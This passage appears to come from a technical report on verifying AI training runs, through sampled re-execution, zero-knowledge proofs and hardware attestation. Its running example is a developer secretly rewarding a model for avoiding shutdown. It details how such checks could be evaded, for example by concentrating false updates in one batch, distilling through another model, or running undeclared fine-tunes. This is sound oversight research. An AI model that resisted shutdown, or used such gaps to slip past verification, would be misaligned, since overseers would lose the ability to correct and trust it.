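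Su and colleagues report that OVIG caught every deviation they tried, including skipped data, outdated updates, lower numerical precision and tampering with the data. It added 14.3 percent to the computation, not counting the one-time work of setting the boundary. Saving the training state every 2,000 steps took about one two-thousandth of the storage that saving every step would require, and OVIG still caught all the tested deviations.

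In the illustrative run, saving the full state every 100 updates would take about 32 terabytes instead of 3.2 petabytes. But the verifier would then have to choose among 100 intervals of 100 updates each. Checking one interval takes as much work as checking 100 single updates, and has the same 10 percent chance of finding one of ten false updates if they are all in different intervals. If all ten are in the same interval, the chance falls to 1 percent.

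OVIG also requires the trainer to pay a deposit, which it loses if it fails an audit. If cheating has a 10 percent chance of detection, the deposit has to be roughly ten times what the trainer would gain by cheating. This may work for a company that sells training by the hour. It is hard to see what deposit would deter a state that wants a military advantage, so an inspector dealing with such a state needs a high chance of detection.

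The system also covers only deviations that appear in the gradients, and Su and colleagues exclude direct manipulation of the optimizer state. A small change to one reward might stay within the boundary. In a batch of 1,024 episodes, a group of 16 contributes about one sixty-fourth of the update, and one slightly altered score in that group contributes much less.

### Recording every update and replaying a few

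Liu and Sharma avoid the storage and rounding problems by rerunning an update while the original is still in memory. In Training Witnesses, a recording program runs beside the trainer and makes an entry for every update. Each entry fixes the data and the weights and optimizer state before and after the update. The program then replays about 1 percent of the updates on the same chips with the same compiled code, so the results should match.

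Hashing billions of weights after every update would slow training down, so the program records a sketch of them. It multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed set of random directions, which gives a much shorter list of numbers, and hashes that list. Suppose a row of the matrix has the weights 2, 1 and −1, and the direction is (2/3, 2/3, 1/3). The result is

(2 × 2 + 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1)) / 3 = 5/3.

Changing only one of the three weights changes the result, but changing two or more in the right proportion can leave it the same, as when you raise the first by 1 and lower the second by 1. With *l* random directions, a change has to alter at least *l* + 1 weights in a row to leave the sketch the same, so small local edits show up.

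The sketches also connect the entries, because the weights after update 5,000 have to match the weights before update 5,001. A mismatch means something changed the model in between. When the program replays an update, it compares the new sketch, the entire optimizer state and one randomly chosen weight.

The trainer has to commit to the result of each update before learning whether the program will replay it, because the choice depends on a hash of the entry, including the weights after the update. Each run also has a number that the verifier registers once, and a run that the trainer abandons counts as a failure. Otherwise the trainer could keep restarting until the random choices missed its false updates.

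The record also contains short hashes of every passage of a certain length in the training data. Anyone who has a text can search the record for it without seeing the rest of the data. An inspector could use this to look for prompts from a suspicious environment, though a reworded prompt would not match.

Liu and Sharma tested the system on language model pretraining, with models of 100 million to 2.02 billion parameters. For the largest model, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. One processor core can check the finished record. These measurements come from two chips and 100 million tokens of training, so they are weak evidence of the overhead on a cluster of thousands of chips.

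The guarantee holds only if the trainer can't alter the recording program. Liu and Sharma assume that a cheater can control the training script, data, memory and storage, but can't forge, copy or modify the part of the program that signs the record. Their implementation protects that part by making its code very hard to understand. They also describe a more secure version, based on cryptographic proofs of what the program did, but they didn't use it because it is slower.

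This assumption seems reasonable for a public leaderboard of research models, one of the uses they propose. But a large developer owns the machines, has skilled engineers and can take as long as it likes to study the recording program. So an inspector would want the program to run on hardware the developer can't tamper with, or would have to re-execute some updates on the inspector's own machines.

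### How many false updates a 1 percent check finds

A record of every update can show that the updates form an unbroken chain. It can't show that the trainer used the declared data and rewards for an update that nobody re-executed. For those, the verifier depends on the sampling formula. If it checks 1 percent of updates and *k* of them are false, its chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.99^k:

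| False updates among 10,000 | Chance that a 1% check finds one | Share to check for a 95% chance | Cost in the illustrative run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 95% | about 330,000 chip-hours |
| 10 | 10% | 26% | about 90,000 chip-hours |
| 100 | 63% | 3% | about 10,000 chip-hours |
| 300 | 95% | 1% | about 3,500 chip-hours |

The figures assume that re-running a false update always detects it. Even with this assumption, a verifier who needs to find ten false updates has to repeat about a quarter of the training computation.

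Whether ten updates matter depends on how little data can change a model. Liu and Sharma write that their system detects, with near certainty, any amount of altered data that would amount to meaningful poisoning. They cite a 2025 paper by Souly and colleagues for what counts as meaningful. Its main claim is its title, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*.

If the number of false updates stays nearly constant as runs get longer, a verifier can't rely on a fixed number of checks. In a run with 10,000 updates, 300 false ones are 3 percent of the total, and 100 random checks find at least one about 95 percent of the time. In a run with 100,000 updates, the same 300 are 0.3 percent, and 100 checks find at least one only about 26 percent of the time. To keep the same chance of finding one, the verifier has to check the same share of every run, so the number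 of checks grows with the length of the run.

The near-certain detection also depends on how the altered data is spread over the run. Liu and Sharma spread it evenly in their tests. Suppose 300 altered episodes were enough to teach a model some unwanted behavior. If each were in a different update, checking 1 percent of the updates would catch at least one altered update about 95 percent of the time. But an update in the illustrative run holds 1,024 episodes, so all 300 could be in a single update, and the chance of catching it would be 1 percent.

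It is unclear whether 300 episodes in one update would change a model as much as 300 spread over many updates. The research on poisoning covers text planted in the training data, so it doesn't show how many altered rewards would make a model resist shutdown. Until someone measures that, a verifier can state which changes it would probably have found, but it can't promise that the ones it would have missed are harmless.

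Besides choosing updates at random, the verifier can improve its odds by checking those in which the weights moved furthest, as Jia and colleagues do. If one environment looks suspicious, the verifier can re-execute every update that used it. An average environment in the illustrative run produced 320 groups of 16 episodes, so it contributed to at most 320 updates. Repeating all 320 would take about 11,000 chip-hours. This would show whether the trainer applied that environment's logged rewards correctly, but it would miss a reward that the developer had logged under a harmless name in another update.

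### What reinforcement learning adds

Most of this research concerns training on a dataset that exists before the run begins, whereas the episodes in reinforcement learning depend on the model's weights when they are generated. Choi and colleagues say their protocol doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, because the prover can't derive a seed from data that doesn't exist yet.

They do describe a variant for data that arrives in batches, in which the prover derives a new seed for each batch and uses it to order the items. This would add little to the illustrative run, because each update uses all of its 1,024 episodes together, leaving hardly any order for the seed to determine.

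The memorization test would also need changes, because it checks for text that becomes more predictable after the model trains on it, and reinforcement learning makes failed attempts less predictable. In the example with scores of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the update makes the model more likely to produce the two attempts that scored 1 and less likely to produce the other two. A verifier would have to check whether each attempt became more predictable if its advantage was positive, or less predictable if it was negative. The effect might be hard to see, because the model generated the episodes itself and they were already fairly predictable to it.

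Re-execution seems to carry over more easily. Liu and Sharma say their method applies to any self-contained function that updates the weights. A reinforcement-learning trainer can be such a function if its inputs include the current weights, the optimizer state and a batch of episodes with their rewards. The transcript must then contain everything the trainer used to compute the update, including which episodes passed the filters.

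The record also has to contain the probability that the generating software assigned to each token. Trainers commonly correct for differences between the generating and training software by multiplying each token's contribution by the trainer's probability divided by the recorded one. If the trainer computes 0.4, the token counts for 0.8 times its normal weight when the recorded probability is 0.5, and 1.6 times when it is 0.25. The recorded probabilities therefore affect the update in much the same way as the rewards do, so the verifier has to check them too, using the declared checkpoint.

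Asynchronous updates, as in INTELLECT-3, make record-keeping harder because the episodes ready for the next update depend on which machines finish first. A verifier can't predict which episodes each batch will contain, but it can re-execute the update if the transcript lists them. The arithmetic is the same whatever order the episodes arrived in. The verifier also checks that every checkpoint named in an episode's log entry appears in the transcript and is no older than the declared limit.

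The verifier checks that the declared weights generated the episodes, that the declared grader scored them, and that training on the scored episodes produced the next weights. The same checks then apply to the episodes those weights generate. If the verifier skips one check, a false record can pass the others. For instance, if the verifier doesn't check which model generated the episodes, a developer could train on episodes from an undeclared model, and every re-executed update would still match.

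The experiments so far fall well short of this. Jia and colleagues worked with image classifiers, Srivastava and colleagues with an image classifier and a fine-tuned language model, and Choi and colleagues and Liu and Sharma with language model pretraining. None reports re-executing a reinforcement-learning run. OVIG is meant for post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning, but its published task includes a dataset the customer fixes in advance. The hashed ledger in *Auditability Is Not One Property* records reinforcement-learning updates, but only for small networks, and it does not certify the training process.

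INTELLECT-2 comes closest in scale, but its validators checked only the episodes, not how the trainer updated the weights. These results give no reason to think re-execution can't work for a trainer of that size. A demonstration would have to show that an outsider can repeat updates spread over hundreds of chips, with a tolerance small enough to reveal a changed reward.

### From the starting checkpoint to the released weights

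Even a perfect check of the reinforcement-learning run covers only part of a model's history. The model started from weights that already had some dispositions, and the developer may have changed it again before release. The verifier therefore needs a transcript of every training stage up to release, and each stage must start from exactly the weights that the previous one produced.

Jia and colleagues similarly require a trainer who starts from an existing model to supply a proof for that model too, and so on back to random weights. The verifier tests whether those random weights follow the declared distribution. If the trainer derives them from a committed seed, as Choi and colleagues suggest, the verifier can compare them with a definite set of numbers.

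An honest developer's chance of passing the entire chain is the product of its chances at each stage. INTELLECT-3 had at least four stages (pretraining, two rounds of supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning). If an honest developer has a 95 percent chance of passing each stage, it has only an 81 percent chance of passing all four. The verifier therefore needs few false alarms at every stage, or a way to investigate failures before treating them as evidence of cheating.

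| Link in the chain | What the verifier needs |
|---|---|
| Random starting weights | The seed and the program that generates the weights from it |
| A starting model from another developer | That developer's own transcript, or else a stated gap in the chain |
| Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning | The data in order, the settings and the checkpoints |
| Reinforcement learning | The manifest, the reward log, the batches and the checkpoints |
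| Averaging several checkpoints, or rounding the weights to save memory | The input weights and the exact procedure, so that the verifier can repeat it |
| Training on another model's outputs | The other model's hash and history, and evidence that it wrote the text |
| Later fine-tunes | A new transcript that starts from the released weights |

A developer that builds on another company's public model may be unable to trace the training back past that model. The verifier can confirm the starting point by checking the hash of the public weights, but it learns nothing about how the other company trained them.

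The end of the chain is fairly easy to check if the developer publishes the weights, because anyone can hash them. In Training Witnesses, the verifier computes the sketch of the released checkpoint, looks for it in the record, and compares a full hash and a sample of individual weights. Rounding the weights before release changes the hash, so the developer has to declare that step, which the verifier can then repeat quickly.

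If customers can only use the model through an online service, the verifier has to test whether the answers come from the final checkpoint. Token-DiFR and the other methods for checking which model generated an episode can do this, though they may miss a light fine-tune. An inspector with access to the serving machines could hash the weights there.

The chain should include later fine-tunes because even a short one can undo what the earlier checks established. A short fine-tune is also the easiest stage to verify once the developer has declared it. *RLVE* gives an upper figure of 1,500 chip-hours for a run, and even at that size the verifier could re-execute the whole run instead of sampling it. Each new version of a deployed model needs its own entry, even if the developer considers the change minor.

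Training on another model's outputs is harder to trace, because the influence comes through the data. Suppose a developer trains one model with rewards for avoiding shutdown, has it write a million answers, and uses them to fine-tune a second model. The second model may pick up some of the behavior. The second model's training transcript would still be accurate, with the right starting weights and data, and updates that match on re-execution. But no reward log in that transcript would mention shutdown.

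The declaration therefore has to say which model wrote any synthetic training data. The verifier needs the hash of that model's weights and its training history, and can use the token checks to test whether that model wrote the text. This can involve several generations of models. Jia and colleagues have a comparable rule for training algorithms, which must come from an accepted list or have their own proof. The verifier could likewise keep a list of models it has checked, to avoid repeating the work for every successor.

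A complete chain would also be strong evidence that no other training shaped the model. If the verifier could check every update from the random starting weights to the released ones, undeclared training could have influenced that model only through its data or graders. If the verifier checks only a sample of updates, it can conclude only that undeclared changes to the weights are unlikely to have affected more than a certain number of updates. The chain also covers only declared models, so a developer can keep a perfect record for the model it releases and train another one on the same cluster with different rewards and no transcript.

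## Zero-knowledge proofs of grading and training

Most of the checks so far require an outside verifier to handle secret material. The verifier needs the grader and the episode to grade an episode again, and the weights to repeat an update. With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer does the computation and hands over a short proof that it was done correctly, which the verifier can check without seeing the secret inputs. The verifier relies on mathematics instead of trusting the developer or a chip maker, but the developer has to do far more computation to produce the proof.

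### How a neural network becomes provable

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the usual approach. The prover rewrites the computation as a large set of equations, then convinces the verifier that it knows values that satisfy all of them. The equations use whole numbers modulo a large prime because that arithmetic is exact. Neural networks use fractions that the chip rounds, so the prover first has to convert them to whole numbers.

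In fixed-point arithmetic, every number is a whole number of small units. With a unit of 0.01, 1.23 becomes 123 and 0.45 becomes 45. Their product is 5,535 units of 0.0001, which the prover converts back to units of 0.01 by dividing by 100 and dropping the remainder, giving 55. To prove this step, the prover shows that 5,535 = 55 × 100 + 35 and that the remainder is between 0 and 99. Without the limit on the remainder, the prover could claim an answer of 54 with 135 left over.

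Most of the work in a language model is matrix multiplication. Recomputing a product would take as long as the original, so the verifier checks it at a random point. Take a small example with C = AB:

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], C = [19 22; 43 50].

The four entries of C define a formula in two variables:

C(u, v) = (1 − u)(1 − v) · 19 + (1 − u)v · 22 + u(1 − v) · 43 + uv · 50.

When u and v are 0 or 1, the formula gives back the entries, but it also has a value everywhere else. A and B have formulas of the same kind. If C really is the product, then for every u and v

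C(u, v) = A(u, 0) · B(0, v) + A(u, 1) · B(1, v).

At u = 2 and v = 3, the right side is 5 × 8 + 6 × 10 = 100, and so is the left. If the prover had written 23 instead of 22, the left side would be 97. A false entry goes undetected only if the two sides still agree at the random point. Many of these systems use numbers about 256 bits long, so the chance of that is negligible.

For large matrices, the sum on the right has thousands of terms. A method called sumcheck checks a sum of 2^n terms in *n* short rounds of question and answer, so 4,096 terms take 12 rounds.

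Some steps are not sums or products. One example is the exponential function used to calculate how much attention a language model gives each earlier word. For these steps, both sides agree on a table of permitted input-output pairs, and the prover shows that every pair it used is in the table. The prover can use the same method to show that a remainder lies between 0 and 99.

The prover must also show that it used the declared weights, so it commits to them beforehand. The random check of each product requires the value of the weight matrix's formula at one point. The prover "opens" the commitment at that point to prove that the committed weights give that value.

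The prover derives the random points from a hash of everything it has committed to so far, so it can't know the points until its values are fixed. No verifier has to be present to pick them.

### Proving a grader's score

*VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026), short for "verifiable reward-model-as-a-service", applies these methods to reward models, which take a prompt and a response and return a numerical score. The intended user is a company that sells scores to customers who don't trust it, but a developer under inspection is in much the same position.

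Each score comes with a proof and several identifiers. The request identifier covers the requester, hashes of the prompt and response, a one-time random number and the policy in force. Other identifiers fix the grading model's weights, the numerical settings, the program that checks the proof and the order of operations. In a reward log, the request identifier could include the episode's hash and the manifest version.

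To show why the identifiers matter, Liao and colleagues built a generic proof of the same kind of computation and changed the information around it. The generic proof caught changes to the score and to the proof itself but remained valid after six other substitutions:

| What changed | What it would mean in a reward log |
|---|---|
| Request identifier | The score belongs to a different episode |
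| Model commitment | A different grading model produced the score |
| Numerical settings | The grader ran with different rounding |
| Identity of the checking program | A different program should check the proof |
| Order of operations | The record describes a different sequence of steps |
| Reuse of an old result | An earlier score appears as a new one |

The generic proof established only that some computation gave this number. The identifiers were not part of the proven claim, so changing them did not invalidate the proof. A version with the identifiers inside the claim rejected all eight kinds of change. This comparison used two very small models, but in tests on full-size reward models, all 13 kinds of tampering were also rejected.

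The proof starts from the numbers that represent the text inside the model, so it does not cover the conversion from text to those numbers. A valid proof therefore does not establish that the grader scored the logged text, or that the text excluded the model's private reasoning. This gap matters for the grading errors at Anthropic and OpenAI. An auditor would still need to inspect the exact grader input.

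The secrecy is also incomplete, because an auditor who checks the link to the weights learns some values computed from them, though not the weights themselves. Liao and colleagues say that hiding these values would need a different kind of commitment or opening.

#### Fixed-point scores

A fixed-point grader doesn't always agree with its ordinary version. Liao and colleagues compared the two on 200 pairs of responses in each of 12 settings, and both versions gave the higher score to the same response in 93.5 to 99 percent of pairs. Agreement was generally worse for longer texts. For the 8-billion-parameter model at 1,024 tokens, scores differed by 2.3 on average, enough to require finer settings under the paper's own acceptance rule.

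If the trainer used the ordinary scores, a proof of the fixed-point scores would not match the reward log. The developer could avoid this by training on the fixed-point scores. The logged scores would then match the proven scores exactly, and the verifier would no longer need a tolerance. In the runs with a full timing breakdown, the prototype took between 1.28 and 11.1 seconds to compute each fixed-point score. At that rate, scoring all 10.24 million episodes of the illustrative run would take roughly 3,600 to 32,000 chip-hours, or less than 2 percent of the run's total.

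#### The cost of proving a reward log

Proving a score takes much longer than computing it. These are the measured times on one A100, a data-center chip, with the totals for a single prover working without a break:

| Reward model and text length | Time per proof | 3,200 sampled episodes | All 10.24 million episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 256 tokens | 49.8 seconds | 44 hours | 16 years |
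| 1 billion parameters, 1,024 tokens | 94.3 seconds | 84 hours | 31 years |
| 3 billion parameters, 512 tokens | 122.9 seconds | 109 hours | 40 years |
| 8 billion parameters, 512 tokens | 206.1 seconds | 183 hours | 67 years |

An auditor needs 1.94 to 5.11 seconds to check each proof, so 3,200 of them take between two and five hours.

Sixteen years for one prover is about 142,000 chip-hours, or 7 percent of the run's chip-hours, and a developer could divide the work among many chips. But the longest text in these tests had 1,024 tokens, while the illustrative run's episodes average 10,000. Quadrupling the text length nearly doubled the proving time for the smallest model, and part of the work grows with the square of the length. Nobody has shown that the proof of a 10,000-token episode would fit in one chip's memory. The times are also based on one to five runs per setting.

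A developer can reduce the computation needed by committing to its log and then proving only the episodes the verifier picks. This gives the same odds of detecting a mismatch as any other sample of 3,200 episodes.

Linking the computation to the committed weights accounts for about three quarters of both the lowest and the highest figure. An earlier version took 3,802 seconds to do this for the 8-billion-parameter model at 1,024 tokens, compared with 198 seconds now, although the two measurements used different settings.

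### Graders that write text or consult outside sources

Many graders are language models that write out an assessment before they give a score, so a proof has to cover every word they generate. Xia and colleagues list a system called DeepProve that proves 86 to 174 tokens per minute for models with only 124 to 270 million parameters. At that speed, proving a 1,000-token assessment takes between 6 and 12 minutes. They also list a vendor's claim of 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model, which would cut the time to about 19 seconds, but the claim comes from a blog post that hasn't been peer reviewed.

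Proofs face a more basic limit when a grader relies on a person, a laboratory experiment or a website. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) shows that, in a standard model of cryptography, no zero-knowledge proof system can cover all such computations. This holds even if the prover and verifier may spend much longer on the proof than the computation took.

They also show a way around it, which is for the outside source to sign each of its answers. The prover can then efficiently prove any computation that uses those answers. Sharif's draft standard would supply such signatures for grading services, though the verifier would still have to trust the source to answer honestly.

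### Proofs of weight updates

A proof of training has to cover the backward pass and the change to the weights as well as the model's output. Sun and Zhang's *zkDL* (2023) claims to be the first zero-knowledge proof of deep-learning training. One obstacle was ReLU, a common function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The proof uses arithmetic modulo a prime, which has no direct way to tell whether a number is negative, and the backward pass depends on the same test. zkDL uses a special proof for ReLU in both the forward and backward passes. It can also combine proofs for different layers and training steps, so the prover doesn't have to work through them in the order training happened.

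*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, a system that lets a developer prove training without deciding in advance how many steps it will take. This suits real training because developers often stop when results level off. The proof covers a committed model and a committed dataset and reveals nothing else about either.

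These systems prove the whole training process. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) describes them as showing that the final model came from the training data and a random seed through a series of steps. Other schemes need less computation because they prove less. Balan and colleagues describe two that prove only randomly chosen parts of training, and Xia and colleagues list one, zkLLMPoT, that proves how well a finished model performs on inputs the auditor chooses. For a 13-billion-parameter model, proving the operations it covers takes 131 seconds, however long the training was. A buyer might want this proof, but it would not help an inspector looking for a hidden reward, because a model can do well on the declared task whatever else it learned.

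Balan and colleagues also point out that proofs of training usually reveal the training procedure, because the program that checks the proof includes that procedure. Developers often treat the procedure as a trade secret, so they may object to such a proof even if it hides the data and weights.

#### Fine-tuning under a policy

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) comes closest to what an inspector needs. The developer commits to its data and to a policy, which can define admissible examples and set quotas. The proof fails if the developer uses an inadmissible example, skips or reorders an update, changes a setting or exceeds a quota. It hides the examples, the gradients and the optimizer state, and can hide which examples the developer selected. The verifier sees a few hashes, the declared budgets and whether the run satisfied the policy.

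A policy for reinforcement learning might require that every reward come from a grader in the manifest. The published system doesn't prove this. It covers a form of fine-tuning that takes less computation because the original model stays fixed and only a small add-on changes. Xia and colleagues report that proving a training step takes 16.8 to 31.2 seconds on two to four chips, and checking the proof takes under 0.2 seconds. The published figures don't include the model's size.

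#### Where the time goes

Xia and colleagues measured several of these systems themselves. VeriLoRA, another system for proving this kind of fine-tuning, took 253 seconds to prove one step of a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,048 tokens, about 11,100 times as long as the step itself. At 64 tokens, the proof took 38 seconds, or 5,000 times as long as the step. VeriLoRA's developers had reported a factor of about 1,000.

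At these overheads, proving the training in the illustrative run looks infeasible. An ordinary update took 35 chip-hours, and all 10,000 updates together took 350,000. At 5,000 to 11,100 times the ordinary compute, proving a single update would take about 175,000 to 390,000 chip-hours. Even at 1,000 times, proving ten updates would take as many chip-hours as the whole training part of the run.

Proving a full update would probably be harder still. VeriLoRA commits to the fixed weights once, which takes 156 to 554 seconds depending on the model, and reuses that commitment at every step. A full update changes all the weights, so the prover needs a new commitment after each one.

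Faster chips may help less than their makers suggest. Xia and colleagues found that the slowest part of a proof depends on the system and the length of the text, so speeding up one operation often makes another the bottleneck. In one published design, part of the proof ran 8 times as fast, but the whole proof ran at most 1.64 times as fast. When Xia and colleagues made four software changes to zkLLM, a system for proving a model's outputs, the total time fell from 29.1 seconds to 29.0.

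Memory can limit proving before time does. Proving one step for a 13-billion-parameter model at 2,048 tokens took 56 gigabytes of memory, more than a 40-gigabyte chip has. The prover has to account for every intermediate value, and those take up far more space than the model.

The measurements also showed that a proof covers only what its program includes. In the version of zkLLM that the researchers modified, the weights were not tied to the proven claim, so a proof still passed after someone changed them.

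### A proposal for frontier training

Baker and colleagues estimated that zero-knowledge proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) argue in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that the high cost comes from how researchers have built the proofs so far. They estimate that their design would add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of a $100 million run, and that a deployable proof of concept could exist within about 36 months.

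Before training, the developer commits to a private description of one training step, the starting weights and the dataset. At every step, its chips compute Merkle roots for six sets of intermediate values in each layer, and devices on the network hash the traffic between machines. The auditor later picks a step, and the developer reruns it on ordinary chips.

The developer then passes the results to a zero-knowledge virtual machine, software that can prove it ran a given program correctly. For most of the matrix products, the virtual machine checks 4,605 random entries instead of repeating the step, and ties each entry to the committed roots. If at least 1 percent of the entries in one of these products are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is about 10^−20. Detecting errors in 0.1 percent of entries with the same assurance would take 46,052 checks.

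The design's equations also describe the chips' own rounding rules instead of using fixed-point numbers, so the proof covers the arithmetic the chips actually did. This requires training to be exactly repeatable, which accounts for most of the overhead.

Peigné and colleagues are open about which parts of the estimate they have measured:

| What the estimate assumes | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Repeatable training costs 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a 7-billion-parameter model on eight chips |
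| Computing the Merkle roots costs 0.5–1.5% | A target; an existing routine adds 1.6–3.3% |
| Each multiplication and addition takes about 90 equations | An estimate, with a range of 50–150 |
| Each chip proves a million equations per second | An assumption that they say may be optimistic |
| The method works for the backward pass | Nobody has shown this for a full language model in floating-point arithmetic |
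| Auditors can match network traffic to the committed values | An unsolved engineering problem |

They call the proof of the backward pass the riskiest of their 13 open problems, because they would have to redesign the protocol if it failed. They propose testing it on a model with one million parameters, while their cost estimate is for training a model with 405 billion.

Proving one full training step would take an estimated 7 hours on 1,024 chips and cost about $14,000. If a $100 million run has 100,000 steps, each step costs $1,000, so the proof would cost about 14 times as much as the step. That is ambitious compared with VeriLoRA, for which Xia and colleagues measured a ratio of 5,000 or more. The gap could come from sampling the entries, which the estimate relies on, whereas VeriLoRA proves all of the arithmetic. Nobody has run the sampled version.

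The estimated overhead of recording the intermediate values may also be too low. Xia and colleagues cite a fine-tuning system that commits to such values during training and later recomputes a sample of them on secure hardware. The system slowed training by 11 to 36 percent.

The budget for proofs is small because the auditor would check very few steps completely. The suggested plan costs about $326,000 and includes 10,000 checks of single operations, 600 checks of one or a few layers, and only ten checks of complete steps. If 100 of the 100,000 steps were false, the ten complete checks would have about a 1 percent chance of including one. The cheaper checks cover more steps, but only a small part of each. For a more demanding case, Peigné and colleagues estimate $7–14 million, which would pay for checking 500 to 1,000 complete steps. If ten steps were false, even 1,000 complete checks would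 have only about a 10 percent chance of including one, the same as any other method that checks 1 percent of the steps.

Without the devices on the network, all the commitments would come from the developer, who could invent a consistent record of training that never happened. But the devices can't capture traffic between chips inside one machine, and large runs send a lot of data that way.

#### Reinforcement learning

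The design covers only models that use all their weights for every token, which many recent models do not. It also covers only pretraining, which leaves out reinforcement learning, the part an inspector of rewards cares about. Peigné and colleagues sketch an extension in which the developer also commits to the random seeds for generating episodes, and the proof shows that the declared model and seeds produced the logged text. A fixed grading program would go into the committed description of training, but a reward model would need its own commitment and training history.

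One recommendation is to start with math and coding tasks, where a fixed program decides the reward. That would leave out graders of open-ended behavior, which seem more likely to reward something like avoiding shutdown.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tentatively favors recomputation on isolated machines, with zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback if they mature and become the better option. Both methods would use random samples from records that the developer had already committed to, so a verifier could start with recomputation and switch to proofs later.

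### Harmful graders and second runs

Suppose a grader gives 1 to every episode in which the model avoids being shut down and 0 to the rest. A developer could prove that it computed each score correctly and used it to update the weights as declared, and the proofs would be valid even though the model had learned to avoid shutdown. Liao and colleagues say their system doesn't certify that a reward model is fair, aligned or hard to exploit.

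Secrecy can make this problem worse. If the developer reveals only hashes of its graders, the inspector can tell that the same graders ran throughout but not what they reward. Someone has to read the committed files, or the developer has to prove something about their contents. Peigné and colleagues suggest running a public classifier on a sample of the committed data inside the proof, to show that the share it flags stays below a limit. An inspector could ask for a similar test of environments and graders, but the classifier might miss a harmful reward with an innocent description.

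A proof also covers only the computation in its statement, so it can't rule out a second run. Peigné and colleagues partly address this by having the developer commit in advance to limits, such as one on total computation. Each step's proof would add to a running total and fail if the total exceeded the limit. Extra steps would also produce extra traffic on the monitored network. A small fine-tune that fits on one machine would produce no such traffic, and the running total would not include it because no one had asked for a proof of it.

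Proving that training did not happen requires evidence about everything the chips did. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes testing a data center's work for a property that serving a model to users naturally has and frontier training cannot have. If all the work has this property, the verifier can rule out frontier training without learning the developer's secrets. The argument depends on what training at frontier scale requires, so it may not extend to a short fine-tune with a different reward.

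## Hardware attestation of training jobs

In hardware attestation, a chip signs a statement about which software it loaded, and its hardware isolates that software from everything else on the machine. The verifier trusts the chip instead of a mathematical proof, which takes far less computing. A zero-knowledge proof of one training step can take thousands of times as much computing as the step itself. In one set of tests, training on protected hardware took 11 to 24 percent longer than usual.

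The protected area is called a trusted execution environment (TEE). *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that the processor shields code and data in a TEE even from the operating system and the hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines. Chip makers sell this protection as "confidential computing". Current versions usually protect a whole virtual machine with its own operating system, so training software can run inside with little rewriting.

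### Remote attestation step by step

Remote attestation lets a verifier check a distant machine in six steps:

1. The maker puts a private signing key in the chip. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes a key that the company fuses into each accelerator at the factory and that no software, firmware or host machine can read.
2. When the machine starts, it hashes the firmware and software it loads. These hashes are called measurements. NVIDIA's accelerators also refuse any firmware that NVIDIA hasn't signed.
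3. The verifier sends a new random number, called a challenge, so that the prover can't reply with an old report.
4. The chip signs a report containing the measurements and the challenge.
5. The verifier checks the signature against the maker's certificates and compares the measurements with the values it expects.
6. If everything matches, a key server releases the data or decryption keys that the job needs.

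A training machine has at least two chips to attest, a processor and an accelerator. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) requires an Intel processor that supports TDX or an AMD processor that supports SEV. The processor and the accelerator each produce their own evidence, and NVIDIA's attestation service can check the two together.

The verifier needs two lists of expected values. Chip makers publish the first, which covers their firmware. The second is the manifest, which contains the hashes of the training program, environments and graders. A match with the first list alone would show that the machine is genuine and has current firmware, but the machine could still be running any training program.

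Commercial users of attestation mostly care about controlling when keys are released. In NVIDIA's design for protected containers, a model stays encrypted until the machine passes attestation, so the company that owns the machine never sees the weights. An inspector could use the same step to enforce the manifest. The developer would encrypt the starting weights and the environments, and the key server would release the keys under rules both sides had agreed on. A job with an undeclared grader would not get the keys. The developer could still run that job from an unencrypted copy, but would have no valid attestation report for the resulting weights.

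Confidential computing normally protects a customer from the company that runs the machines. The customer chooses the software, can change it, and checks the attestation. In an inspection, the customer is the developer, whom the verifier does not trust. An administrator who can log in to the protected virtual machine might change the training program after the machine has measured it.

*EnclaveX* (2026) describes a system designed to protect programs from such administrators. A module in the virtual machine's operating system measures each machine-learning program as it runs, and a central service gives the program its secrets only after attestation. The system also disables memory dumps, which would copy a program's data out of memory. These protections depend on the central service and its policies, so an inspector would have to run the service or at least approve the policies.

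### One chain for code, log and weights

A report from the start of a run shows which program the machine loaded, but not which rewards the program used or which weights it produced. The program can add this information by including hashes of its inputs and outputs in later reports. For update *t*, it could compute

c_t = H(c_{t−1} ‖ P ‖ M ‖ W_t ‖ R_t ‖ W_{t+1}),

where P is the hash of the training program and M is the root of the current manifest. W_t and W_{t+1} are hashes of the weights and optimizer state before and after the update, and R_t is the Merkle root of its 1,024 reward-log entries. The chip then signs a report that contains c_t.

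A single signature covers the code, the log and the weights. Each link in the chain starts from the final weights of the previous link, so a verifier could detect a change to the weights between updates.

An ordinary hash chain can't show that its entries are true, but in an attested job the inspector can read the program that writes them. If that program always logs the reward it passes to the trainer, nobody can log 0.9 and train on 0.2 without changing the program, which would change its measurement.

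*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that produces such reports for work on language models. Getting signed evidence from the processor and the accelerator took between 0.7 and 1.6 seconds. At one second per report, signing a report for each of the 10,000 updates in the illustrative 20-day run would take less than three hours in total.

Generating a separate report for each of the 10.24 million episodes would take one machine about 118 days. The program can avoid this by creating its own signing key in protected memory and including the public half in its first report. It can then sign each log entry as the episode finishes, and anyone can trace the signature back to the attested program.

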